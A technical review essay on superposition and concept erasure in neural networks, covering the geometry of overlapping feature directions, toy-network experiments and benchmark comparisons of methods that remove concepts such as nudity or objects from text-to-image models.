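One reason concepts share neurons is a rotated basis, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with two neurons and two features. If nudity points along (0.71, 0.71) and bridges along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Switching off the first neuron halves the nudity reading of a nude image and gives it a bridge reading of −0.5. It also halves the bridge reading of a picture of a bridge. Removing the nudity direction instead doesn't change the bridge reading. Damage to one concept from switching off another's neurons is therefore weak evidence that the two are inseparable.

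Two features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. A network starts training with random weights, so both features may happen to excite the same neuron. Training can strengthen both connections, and a penalty on large activations can then preserve the overlap. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a mathematical analysis by Lecomte and colleagues shows that a constant fraction of features can collide in this way even when there are more neurons than features, so widening the network does not eliminate these collisions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) identify noise during training as another cause. If training randomly switches neurons off, a network can do better by storing each feature in several of them.

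### Neurons that track a word

Some neurons in language models look polysemantic because they respond to a word that has several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how common this is with 407 ambiguous words and nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the neurons' activations in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
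|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" for money in both | "Bank" for money and for a river |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than synonyms did, the opposite of what would happen if neurons mostly tracked meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. The difference shrinks in deeper layers. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 of the range between the most and least similar kinds of pair in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

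This affects how researchers count polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa used a standard score to flag such neurons on their sentences, and about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word but not a concept, though that figure holds only for inputs with ambiguous words. Their correction, which they regard as conservative, relabelled 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average over all layers. Roughly nine in ten flagged neurons still need another explanation, and Ait Hou and Hwa say their findings don't rule out genuine superposition.

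Ait Hou and Hwa also examined sparse autoencoders, the remedy usually proposed for superposition. Between 18% and 36% of the learned features that were active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses, and a GPT-2 autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. One feature responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They interpret this as a feature for word form, but a feature that responds to so many words can't represent any one of them specifically.

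The practical risk in erasure is that an edit targets a word instead of a concept. "Shoot" can mean firing at a person or filming a scene, and "breast" appears in recipes as well as in pornography. Ait Hou and Hwa tried something comparable when they used ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to change what a model predicts for one sense of a word. Limiting the edit to neurons that distinguish the senses raised its selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically solid but small gain. The word-form signal was easier to remove. Deleting 20 directions, at most 1% of the dimensions, closed 37–51% of the gap between the two kinds of pair. None of the nine models was the text encoder of an image generator, so the size of the effect in those encoders is unknown.

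### Why unrelated concepts can end up together

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Incidental interference could make nudity share dimensions with an unrelated concept, such as bridges.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested whether the same pairs of features overlap in models trained from different random starting weights. The researchers trained ten small models in each setting, measured how much every pair of features overlapped, and compared the patterns across models. The patterns had a correlation of only 0.17–0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80–0.92 when there were correlations across all the inputs. So when the data doesn't influence which features overlap, the pairings are nearly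 random. A list of the concepts damaged by a removal in one model might then be of little use for the next, even if the developer changed only the random starting weights.

In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, the data did guide the arrangement of features. Features that occurred together usually ended up perpendicular. If there was too little room, they lay side by side, and with less room still they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, because the decoder for such a pair fails only when both features are present. Two concepts that never appear in the same image can therefore share a dimension with almost no error.

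Nudity and anatomy often appear together, but it is uncertain how this affects the overlap between their representations in a network. The network might keep them further apart than unrelated concepts to limit interference, which would make it easier to remove nudity without damaging anatomy. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that correlated features can also be arranged so that their overlap helps, because each feature's signal reinforces the other's. Networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, have a reason to use this arrangement. If they do, their representations of nudity and anatomy would overlap.

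Bui and colleagues found that erasing a concept from real image generators damaged mainly related concepts, whichever anchor they used. This is evidence against frequent strong overlaps between unrelated concepts, at least among the 25 they tested. The two exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, which every erasure damaged. An accidental overlap with one erased concept wouldn't explain that. More likely, the model represented both too weakly to withstand any change.

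### The cost of removing one direction

The damage from overlap follows from simple geometry. Let *a* be the direction of a benign concept A and *b* the direction of the target B, both with length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Split *a* into a part along *b* and a part perpendicular to it, where *s* is a perpendicular direction of length 1:

$$a = \rho\, b + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

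The plainest edit is orthogonal removal, *P* = *I* − *bb*ᵀ, which deletes everything along *b*. It turns *a* into √(1−ρ²) *s*, so

$$\lVert Pa\rVert^2 = 1-\rho^2$$

A cleverer linear map could remove B and leave A exactly as it was, which means *Pb* = 0 and *Pa* = *a*. Applying *P* to the split form of *a* gives

$$a = Pa = \rho\,Pb + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps \quad\Rightarrow\quad Ps = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

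Since *s* and *a* both have length 1, the map stretches *s* by a factor of 1/√(1−ρ²). No map that meets the two conditions can avoid this, and *Hidden not Deleted* proves that a map with exactly this amplification exists.

| Cosine ρ | Squared length of A after plain removal | Least amplification that keeps A exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| −1 | 0 | Impossible |

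The amplification is harmful because it applies equally to noise and any third concept along *s*, turning them into false readings of A. When ρ is 0.95, the perpendicular part of *a* has a length of 0.31, so the map has to enlarge everything along *s* by a factor of 3.2 to rebuild A. When ρ is −1, the two concepts lie on one line and *a* has no perpendicular part, so any map that sends *b* to zero also sends *a* to zero.

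An engineer can settle for less than perfection. If the map may amplify by at most *K*, leaves at most ε of the target and shifts A by at most δ, then

$$\delta + |\rho|\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

If the cosine between A and the target is 0.95, an edit that removes the target completely and at most doubles the length of any vector must move A by at least 38% of A's length. If a fifth of the target can remain, the minimum falls to 19%.

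The damage remains even when the labels for A and B are independent. In the earlier example, by contrast, LEACE, the linear eraser that equalises the average activations of two groups, damaged "medical" because the labels were correlated, even when the concepts' directions were perpendicular. The limits described here apply only to linear edits of a fixed activation. An engineer can avoid them by changing how later layers use the activation or by retraining the layers that produce it.

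### Sixteen features in four dimensions

*Hidden not Deleted* tests all three options in networks so small that the researchers know every feature's direction. Each network receives 16 features, and each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses the 16 strengths into four numbers, and a decoder that ends in a ReLU reconstructs the strengths from those numbers. In the main experiments, the researchers gave A and B exactly opposite directions and kept the encoder fixed. They then tried to stop the network from outputting B without making its output for A less accurate.

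The table gives averages over 30 networks. The AUROC is for detecting B from its output (0.5 is chance), and the errors are mean squared errors:

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Projection that removes B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Training B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

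Both linear edits removed B, but they more than doubled the error on A. The distribution of strengths implies that a network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, slightly lower than the error after either edit. Training B's output towards zero necessarily left A unharmed, because with a fixed encoder the weights for B's output don't affect any other output.

But this last method only hid B. Suppression had made B's score negative on nearly every input, and the ReLU turned those negative scores into zero. Before the ReLU, the score still rose when B was present. Each output has a bias, a constant that the network adds before the ReLU. In a larger set of 100 networks, the researchers restored only B's bias to its old value, and the AUROC for B rose from 0.505 to 0.815.

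The recovery was partial. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Some of the loss is permanent in these networks because only the difference between A and B survives. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

The researchers also replaced the ReLU on B's output with the absolute value, which made the output large again. But it was larger for A than for B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159, so a larger output alone would have been misleading. A test of whether an erased concept has come back therefore needs inputs without the concept as well as inputs with it.

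The recovery doesn't depend on A and B being opposite. With perpendicular directions, restoring the bias worked equally well (0.811). It depends more on the rest of the design:

- With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias brought the AUROC only to 0.538.
- With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its size, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851 without any repair.
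- In networks that had learned their own encoders, restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression.

### When the encoder can change

However, when suppression training could also change the encoder, and the encoder learned as fast as the decoder, B's direction shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, which is chance, and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

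In a follow-up, the researchers removed the penalty on B's output and trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's direction still shrank to 0.0025. It didn't shrink when they set B to zero in the inputs. B was independent of the other features, so in a shared space it acted as noise that made them harder to reconstruct, and training reduced the noise. This suggests that ordinary training on benign material could help remove a target if the target still appears in the inputs and doesn't help predict anything benign. Nudity in a medical picture would often help predict benign content, so it often wouldn't meet the second condition.

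Even then B had not entirely gone. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. A little noise in the four numbers reduced that to chance. (Whether large models have really lost an erased concept is a separate question with its own tests.)

The researchers had imposed the opposite directions, so they also checked whether training produces them by itself. In 1,200 further runs the networks learned their own encoders, and the researchers varied how often they removed A or B from inputs that contained both. They counted the runs in which the cosine between A and B ended below −0.9:

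| Share of joint appearances removed | Runs with nearly opposite directions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 of 240 (5%) |
| 25% | 61 of 240 (25%) |
| 50% | 76 of 240 (32%) |
| 75% | 89 of 240 (37%) |
| 100% | 116 of 240 (48%) |

Features that seldom occur together thus end up on opposite directions far more often, as Elhage and colleagues found. Preventing A and B from appearing together also makes each of them rarer, which could contribute to the effect. Features present in 10% of inputs drop only to 9.5%, but those present in 50% drop to 37.5%.

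### From toy networks to large models

The algebra applies to any two directions, however many dimensions the space has. The toy networks are also counterexamples to the claim that a model has forgotten a concept if the concept no longer appears in its output. They can't show how often two concepts overlap strongly in a large model, or whether the same training dynamics occur there. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises from their toy models to real networks.

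Size matters a great deal for how much overlap is unavoidable. If *d* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, the Welch bound, says that at least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

or more. For 16 features in four dimensions this is 0.45. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03, although the network packs in far more features per dimension. At that cosine, removing one concept costs another about a thousandth of its squared length. *HOSE* (2026), a method that edits text embeddings, relies on the same expectation when it proposes to remove several unrelated concepts at once.

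This is the best case, and training may not reach it. The small losses also add up as an engineer removes more directions. If the features are evenly spread over 1,000 dimensions, deleting 16 directions removes an average of 1.6% of their squared length, and deleting 100 removes 10%. Removing a broad concept such as violence, which may require deleting many directions, therefore damages other features more than removing a narrow one, even if none of them lies unusually close to a deleted direction.

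Researchers haven't settled whether large models use superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats it as a hypothesis for language models, partly because sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in networks without it. Bereska and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate the number of features per neuron. In toy networks, their estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true number, but nobody knows the true number in a real model to check the estimate against.

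Damage to unrelated concepts in a large model may also come from the erasure method. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which SAeUron completely erased Van Gogh's style, but its average erasure rate for unrelated concepts was also 100%. The paper's proposed method, CeFlune, edits selected neurons and had an average rate of 3.0% for unrelated concepts and 22.8% for related ones. Both methods were applied to the same model, so overlap between its concepts can't by itself explain why SAeUron erased all the unrelated concepts tested.

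## Overlap inside image generators and the limit it sets

The algebra of overlapping directions treats each concept as a single direction. In an image generator, prompts about horses produce different activations depending on the scene and the wording, and these activations together cover a region. Wang and colleagues estimate how much of a concept's region other concepts also occupy, and argue that this share limits how cleanly any method can erase the concept.

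### Concepts as regions of activation

Let Φ(*p*) be the activation that a prompt *p* produces at one chosen layer and denoising step. Wang and colleagues chose a cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, halfway through the 50 steps. The region *R*ᵤ of a target *u* is the set of activations from all prompts whose images show *u*, according to some detector. To give this set of points a volume, the definition also includes everything within a distance ρ of any of them. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of this thickened region that lies inside the thickened regions of other concepts:

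$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{\rho}\cap \bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{\rho}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{\rho}\big)}$$

If κ is 0, the target has its region to itself. If κ is 1, other concepts occupy all of it.

The middle of the network is a reasonable place to measure this overlap. *DSS* (2026) steers generation only when a gate detects the target concept, and it compares possible signals for that gate. In its examples, text embeddings react to sensitive words even when the finished image is harmless, while activations in the middle of the U-Net match the image better.

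Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples because volumes can't be computed in a space with so many dimensions. For each target, they picked ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts. They used the same 50 prompts for every concept, changing only the concept word. They counted a candidate as a neighbour if its average activation was close enough to the target's. Their estimate of κ is the share of the target's 50 activations that lie within a distance ρ of a neighbour's activation, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's own activations. The estimate was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

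These values depend on the step and layer at which the team measured them. For castle, κ was 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40, and it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the five targets was much more stable, and the team bases its claims on that ranking.

### The trade-off theorem

Two numbers describe the erased model. The first, ε, is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. If ε is 0.05, even the most suggestive prompt yields the target at most 5% of the time. The second, γ, is a ceiling on how far the erasure moves the activations of benign prompts, on average. The theorem states that the two can't both be small:

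$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

*L* measures how sensitive the images are to the activations. It is the most that the probability that an image shows a concept can change when an activation moves by one unit. If *L* is 0.1, moving an activation by two units changes that probability by at most 0.2.

The proof has three steps:

1. Before erasure, a prompt in the target's region produces the target (the proof takes the probability to be 1). Afterwards the probability is at most ε. It has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/*L*.
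2. Benign concepts occupy a share κ of the target's region. Benign prompts whose activations lie in this overlap must move just as far.
3. If at least a share κ of all benign prompts lie in the overlap, the average movement of benign prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/*L*.

For ε = 0.05, the minimum average movement is 0.76/*L* when κ is 0.8 and about 0.26/*L* when κ is 0.27. Wang and colleagues estimate *L* at about 0.174, which makes these minimums about 4.4 and 1.5 units. For comparison, six methods that erased "horse" moved the activations of horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units.

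An engineer can also cap the damage and calculate how much of the target must remain. If benign activations may move by only 2 units on average and κ = 0.8, the model must still produce the target at least 56% of the time for some prompt. If κ = 0.27, the theorem sets no minimum.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is smoothness, the assumption that a single modest *L* exists. Wang and colleagues tested it in the unedited model on hundreds of pairs of prompts, from synonyms to unrelated concepts, and no pair exceeded *L* = 0.174. Any finite set of pairs satisfies some *L*, so the lack of violations means little, but the low value is informative. The proof also assumes smoothness when comparing the same prompt before and after the edit.

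That comparison can fail badly. SEOT, a method that adjusts the text embedding during generation, kept the target out of 82.6% of images whose prompts named it, yet it produced no measurable movement in the activations at the later layer tested. A filter that blocks finished images would move no activations. For such methods, *L* would have to be enormous, and the limit would shrink to almost nothing.

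The second premise, minimum displacement, is that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some amount. Step 1 derives this from smoothness, so it fails wherever smoothness fails. It held for the six methods tested on "horse", all of which change the model's weights. All six also moved neighbouring concepts further than unrelated ones. TRUST, for instance, moved horse prompts by 15.8 units, neighbours by 8.8 and unrelated concepts by 3.1.

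The third step, from κ to γ, is the weakest. κ is a share of the target's region, but γ is an average over benign prompts, so Wang and colleagues assume in Appendix G that at least a share κ of benign prompts fall in the overlap. They write that this holds if prompts are spread roughly evenly over each concept's region, but it can fail even then. Suppose there are 100 benign concepts with regions as large as the target's. One of them covers four-fifths of the target's region, and the other 99 don't overlap it. Then κ is 0.8, but only 0.8% of benign prompts are in the overlap, so the guaranteed average movement is a hundredth of what the theorem states.

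A safer version replaces κ with *q*, the share of benign prompts that fall in the overlap. For most targets, *q* is probably small across everything people ask an image generator to draw, but it could still be large for a single neighbour. A medical illustrator, for example, needs to know the share of surgical prompts that fall in the violence region, which may differ greatly from the share of the violence region that surgery covers.

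Smoothness also restricts which prompts can be in the overlap. If one prompt always produces the target and another never does, their activations must be at least 1/*L* apart, or 5.7 units with the measured *L*. A prompt at a smaller distance *r* from the first must produce the target with probability at least 1 − *Lr*, and erasure forces its activations to move by only (1 − ε)/*L* − *r*. So the proof mainly shows that erasure must change benign prompts that often produced the target already, such as a request for an anatomy plate that usually yields a nude, and it does not show that erasing horses must damage images of donkeys.

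Finally, an activation could move a long way and still produce a good image of a donkey, because smoothness sets a maximum on how much an image can change when its activation moves, but no minimum. The theorem is therefore best read as a prediction that targets with more overlap will be harder to erase cleanly, and experiments have to test that prediction.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues erased the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods, then used four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts named the target, and indirect prompts used only words that often accompany it in captions. The third kind named the target's neighbours, and the fourth named unrelated concepts. A CLIP classifier gave each image one of 65 labels.

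In the table, "erasure" is the share of images from direct prompts that the classifier no longer labelled as the target. "Neighbours preserved" is the accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. Both are averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron, whose averages exclude castle.

| Method | Type | Erasure | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8 | 18.0 |
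| CPE | Fine-tuning of added gates | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| SLD | During generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| RECE | Closed-form | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning of selected neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning of selected weights | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| SAFREE | During generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SEOT | During generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
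| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| SAeUron | During generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |

No method scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours. These thresholds are only round numbers, and TRUST missed the second by less than four points, but the pattern is clear enough. The damage is concentrated on neighbours, since every method except STEREO kept more than 85% of the original accuracy on unrelated concepts.

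STEREO first learns artificial words that bring the target back, then suppresses the whole space they span. With STEREO, the target appears in 3.5% of images from indirect prompts, compared with 24.5% for SEOT and 58.7% for the original model. *ActErase* (2026) reports that STEREO removes objects thoroughly but significantly impairs the generation of other objects.

To test the theorem's prediction, the comparison has to hold erasure roughly constant. STEREO and AdvUnlearn come closest, since each removed at least 93% of every target. Both preserved fewer neighbours as κ rose. The last column of this table is a count of neighbours that are themselves kinds of the target:

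| Target | κ | Neighbours preserved, STEREO | Neighbours preserved, AdvUnlearn | Neighbours that are kinds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 83.10 | 0 of 6 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 72.40 | 1 of 5 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 71.42 | 4 of 7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 67.37 | 4 of 5 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 63.05 | 5 of 5 |

The last column suggests a second explanation, which is that some neighbours were examples of the target itself. The neighbours of "dog" were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. A model that can still draw beagles has not fully forgotten dogs, so STEREO's score of 1.81 could equally reflect thorough erasure. The neighbours of "horse" included mares, stallions, foals and ponies, and mares alone covered 78% of the horse region, compared with 41% for donkeys, 30% for zebras and 22% for mules. The results for cat and castle are better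 evidence of collateral damage, because nearly all of their neighbours were different things, such as tigers and palaces. Some of the counts are debatable, since a keep is part of a castle, but including it would not change the order. AdvUnlearn erased both cat and castle completely and preserved 72% and 83% of their neighbours.

Wang and colleagues also measured directly how far neighbours' activations moved. For STEREO, the movement was close to proportional to κ, rising from 75.9 for castle to 257.0 for dog. The *L* that would make the theorem exact was nearly the same for every target, about 0.0034. The pattern did not hold for SalUn, where the correlation between κ and movement was only 0.10. The calculation also assumes that STEREO is exactly at the limit. The *L* from the earlier test was 0.174, about fifty times as large, though it came from a different layer and from averaged activations.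 A proper test would require measuring *L* independently in the same units.

Five more targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) gave weaker support. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The loss therefore grew by less than a fifth while κ more than doubled. Erasure strength also varied here, with ESD removing 98% of snakes but only 40% of trees.

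On Stable Diffusion 1.4, only castle and snake had individual results above both thresholds. SEOT scored 98.0 on erasure and 98.2 on neighbours for castle, while ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3 for snake. All the neighbours of "snake" were themselves snakes, including cobras and pythons, so after ESD the model mostly stopped drawing "a snake" but could still draw a cobra.

### Newer models and untested concepts

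The evidence from newer models is mixed. On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with similar cross-attention layers, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD:

| Target on SDXL | κ | Erasure | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Damage again rises with κ. But cat and castle both pass the two thresholds that no method passed on average on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though their regions overlap heavily with others. So a concept can be erased fairly cleanly despite substantial overlap, at least when prompts name the target. The team gives no leakage figures for SDXL.

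Erasure seems to work less well on FLUX. The ESD erasures described earlier preserved fewer than half the neighbours and removed only 78–85% of the targets when prompts named them. FLUX processes text and image together and has no layer that matches the one used to measure overlap in Stable Diffusion. A substitute measure gave overlaps near 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so the relation between κ and damage remains untested on this design.

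The text encoder may not be the source of the damage to neighbouring concepts. In SDXL's CLIP embeddings, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with their neighbours. By the same measure, none of the five targets overlapped with its neighbours in the embeddings of FLUX's T5 text encoder. Neighbours in FLUX still suffered considerable damage, so replacing CLIP with T5 evidently doesn't prevent it.

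Wang and colleagues did not test nudity, violence or any other harmful concept, so they give no κ for them. The linear probes described earlier separated unsafe prompts from harmless lookalikes fairly well, which is mildly encouraging, but two regions can lie on opposite sides of a boundary and still be close enough to count as overlapping.

### EraseBench

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces *EraseBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts that avoids some of the confusion between neighbours of the target and kinds of the target. It pairs each target with paraphrases that should be erased along with it and similar concepts that should remain. Erasing "cat" should also remove kittens and tabbies but leave tigers and panthers. Erasing "dog" should also remove puppies and beagles, which Wang and colleagues counted as neighbours to preserve.

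The benchmark covers four relationships: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of a wider category (goldfish and guppies), and things that people mention in pairs (sun and moon). Many of the concepts came from a language model, and people removed those that image generators rendered badly. Each concept has more than ten prompts. The team generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used CLIP to check whether the requested concept appeared.

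These are the percentages of images that CLIP recognised after each method erased "cat":

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 90 | 68 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 27 | 15 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 99 | 77 |

Receler, which adds small trained "eraser" layers after cross-attention, removed cats and kittens but also most tigers. AdvUnlearn preserved tigers almost perfectly but failed to remove kittens. MACE is perhaps the best compromise, though it removed nearly half the panthers. All five methods still drew houses and hot-air balloons without error.

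Across the ten lookalike targets, four of the methods lowered recognition of similar concepts from 85.0% to between 64% and 66%. UCE lowered it only to 82.7%, but the target still appeared in 41.8% of images, and in 68.3% when the prompt paraphrased it.

Measuring recognition alone also understates the damage. A model trained on human feedback scored images for visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner images. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related images fell from 87.7 to 72.4, about as much as with the harsher methods. Eleven people who compared pairs of images from the original model and from UCE generally preferred the original's quality.

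Amara and colleagues then added similar concepts, such as tigers and panthers, to the retain set one at a time. Images of those concepts improved, though not to their original quality, and the model gradually began to generate cats again. The team shows this with example images rather than counts, but it is the trade-off one would expect if the concepts overlap.

### The Venus de Milo and boxing

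*EraseBench* also includes explicit concepts, which come closer to the subject of nudity and violence than anything in the 13-method comparison. Here are some of them:

| Target | Paraphrase to remove | Similar concept to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Naked body | Statue of Venus de Milo |
| Fight | Physical combat | Boxing |
| Blood | Red bodily fluid | Veins |
| Gun | Firearm | Weapon |

These tests are well chosen, except the last, because every gun is a weapon. But Amara and colleagues report only a combined score for each group of concepts. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the target is absent, how often its paraphrases are absent, and how often similar concepts survive. For the group that contains nudity and fighting, the score was 62.6 for UCE, 58.3 for AdvUnlearn and 56.3 for Receler, compared with 23.5 for the unedited model.

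A score of 62.6 could come from a method that removed 90% of targets and 90% of paraphrases but preserved only 39% of similar concepts, or from one that removed only 39% of targets but removed 90% of paraphrases and preserved 90% of similar concepts. A museum therefore can't tell from the published scores whether a model can still generate the Venus de Milo.

### Red cars and wooden birds

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) use a more mechanical definition of what should disappear in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car", to make 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Erasing "car" should remove every kind of car, including red ones, while erasing only "red car" should not affect a red bus.

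In their examples, neither happens. After the erasure of "car" the model still draws a red car, and after the erasure of "red car" it has trouble with a red bus. The averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4, as judged by CLIP, show the same two failures:

| Method | Images that still show the target | Images that show a concept to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
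| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

Concepts close to the target suffered most. The figures in the right-hand column are still surprisingly low, given that they cover many objects unrelated to the target and the other two studies found almost no damage to unrelated concepts. The difference may arise because prompts with several attributes are easier to disrupt, but the studies don't settle the disagreement.

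Erasing a general category worked worst. After each method had erased "vehicle", more than 91% of images from prompts for particular vehicles still showed a vehicle. Similarly, gunfights and riots still appeared after two methods had erased violence.

Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object can cause its attributes to appear on another object in the prompt, a kind of damage that has little to do with how similar the concepts are. For example, when they erased "bench" and asked for "a wooden bench and a bird", the model sometimes left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. In tests with such prompts, the second object took on the attribute in 35.0% of images from the unedited model, and in between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM) after erasure.

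Maps of the model's attention suggest that this happens because the word "wooden" remains in the prompt after the bench has gone, and the part of the image that forms the bird then attends to it. A bird and a bench needn't overlap in activation space for this to happen, so κ would not predict it. The benchmark covers only objects and simple attributes, but prompts for violent scenes also contain many descriptive words that could attach to something else.

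### How close better methods come

Many researchers regard collateral damage as an engineering problem, and the 13-method comparison supports this view. STEREO and CPE both removed more than 99% of the named targets, but CPE preserved 71.9% of neighbouring concepts while STEREO preserved only 18.0%, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

*Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for CPE's improvement. It argues that changing cross-attention weights amounts to adding a linear module, which may not preserve a varied set of other concepts. As the earlier algebra showed, a linear edit moves every word that partly points the same way as the target. CPE adds nonlinear gates, which can in principle respond strongly to the target and hardly at all to a neighbour. In Lee and colleagues'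 own tests on celebrities, artistic styles and explicit content, CPE kept other concepts better than earlier methods did, though it still lost more than a quarter of the neighbours in the independent comparison.

TRUST tries to edit only the neurons responsible for the target concept. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) observed that these neurons change during training, so TRUST identifies them again during fine-tuning. They report that this changed FID by only 0.016, but FID barely reflects damage to neighbouring concepts. In the independent comparison, TRUST preserved 98.0% of unrelated concepts but 76.4% of neighbouring ones.

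UCE preserved 88.6% of neighbours even though Wang and colleagues gave it no list of concepts to protect. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports that listing more artists to preserve reduces the damage to nearby artists outside the list, so UCE could probably preserve more neighbours with such a list. Its weakness is erasure, which averaged 80.6% and varied widely between targets. The retain-set experiments with cats suggest that protecting more neighbours would weaken erasure further.

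Some recent methods choose the direction of the edit with the neighbours in mind. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) records the value vectors that cross-attention computes for a set of concepts to keep, and summarises in a matrix Σ how strongly they use each direction. If *t* is the target's vector, the method erases along

$$d = \Sigma^{-1}t$$

instead of along *t* itself. Suppose *t* is (1, 1), and Σ has the value 10 for the first axis and 1 for the second because the concepts to keep rely mostly on the first. Then *d* is (0.1, 1), and the edit largely spares the shared axis. This should help whenever the target has a component of its own. If the target consists entirely of shared components, no safe direction is available.

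Work on newer generators still describes a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving others. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports successful erasures on Z-Image that preserve other concepts. It also finds that background and pose change less when the edit covers only the words that name the target than when it also covers the marker at the end of the prompt. *Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* says that methods often weaken related concepts even when they confine the edit to the target's part of the image.

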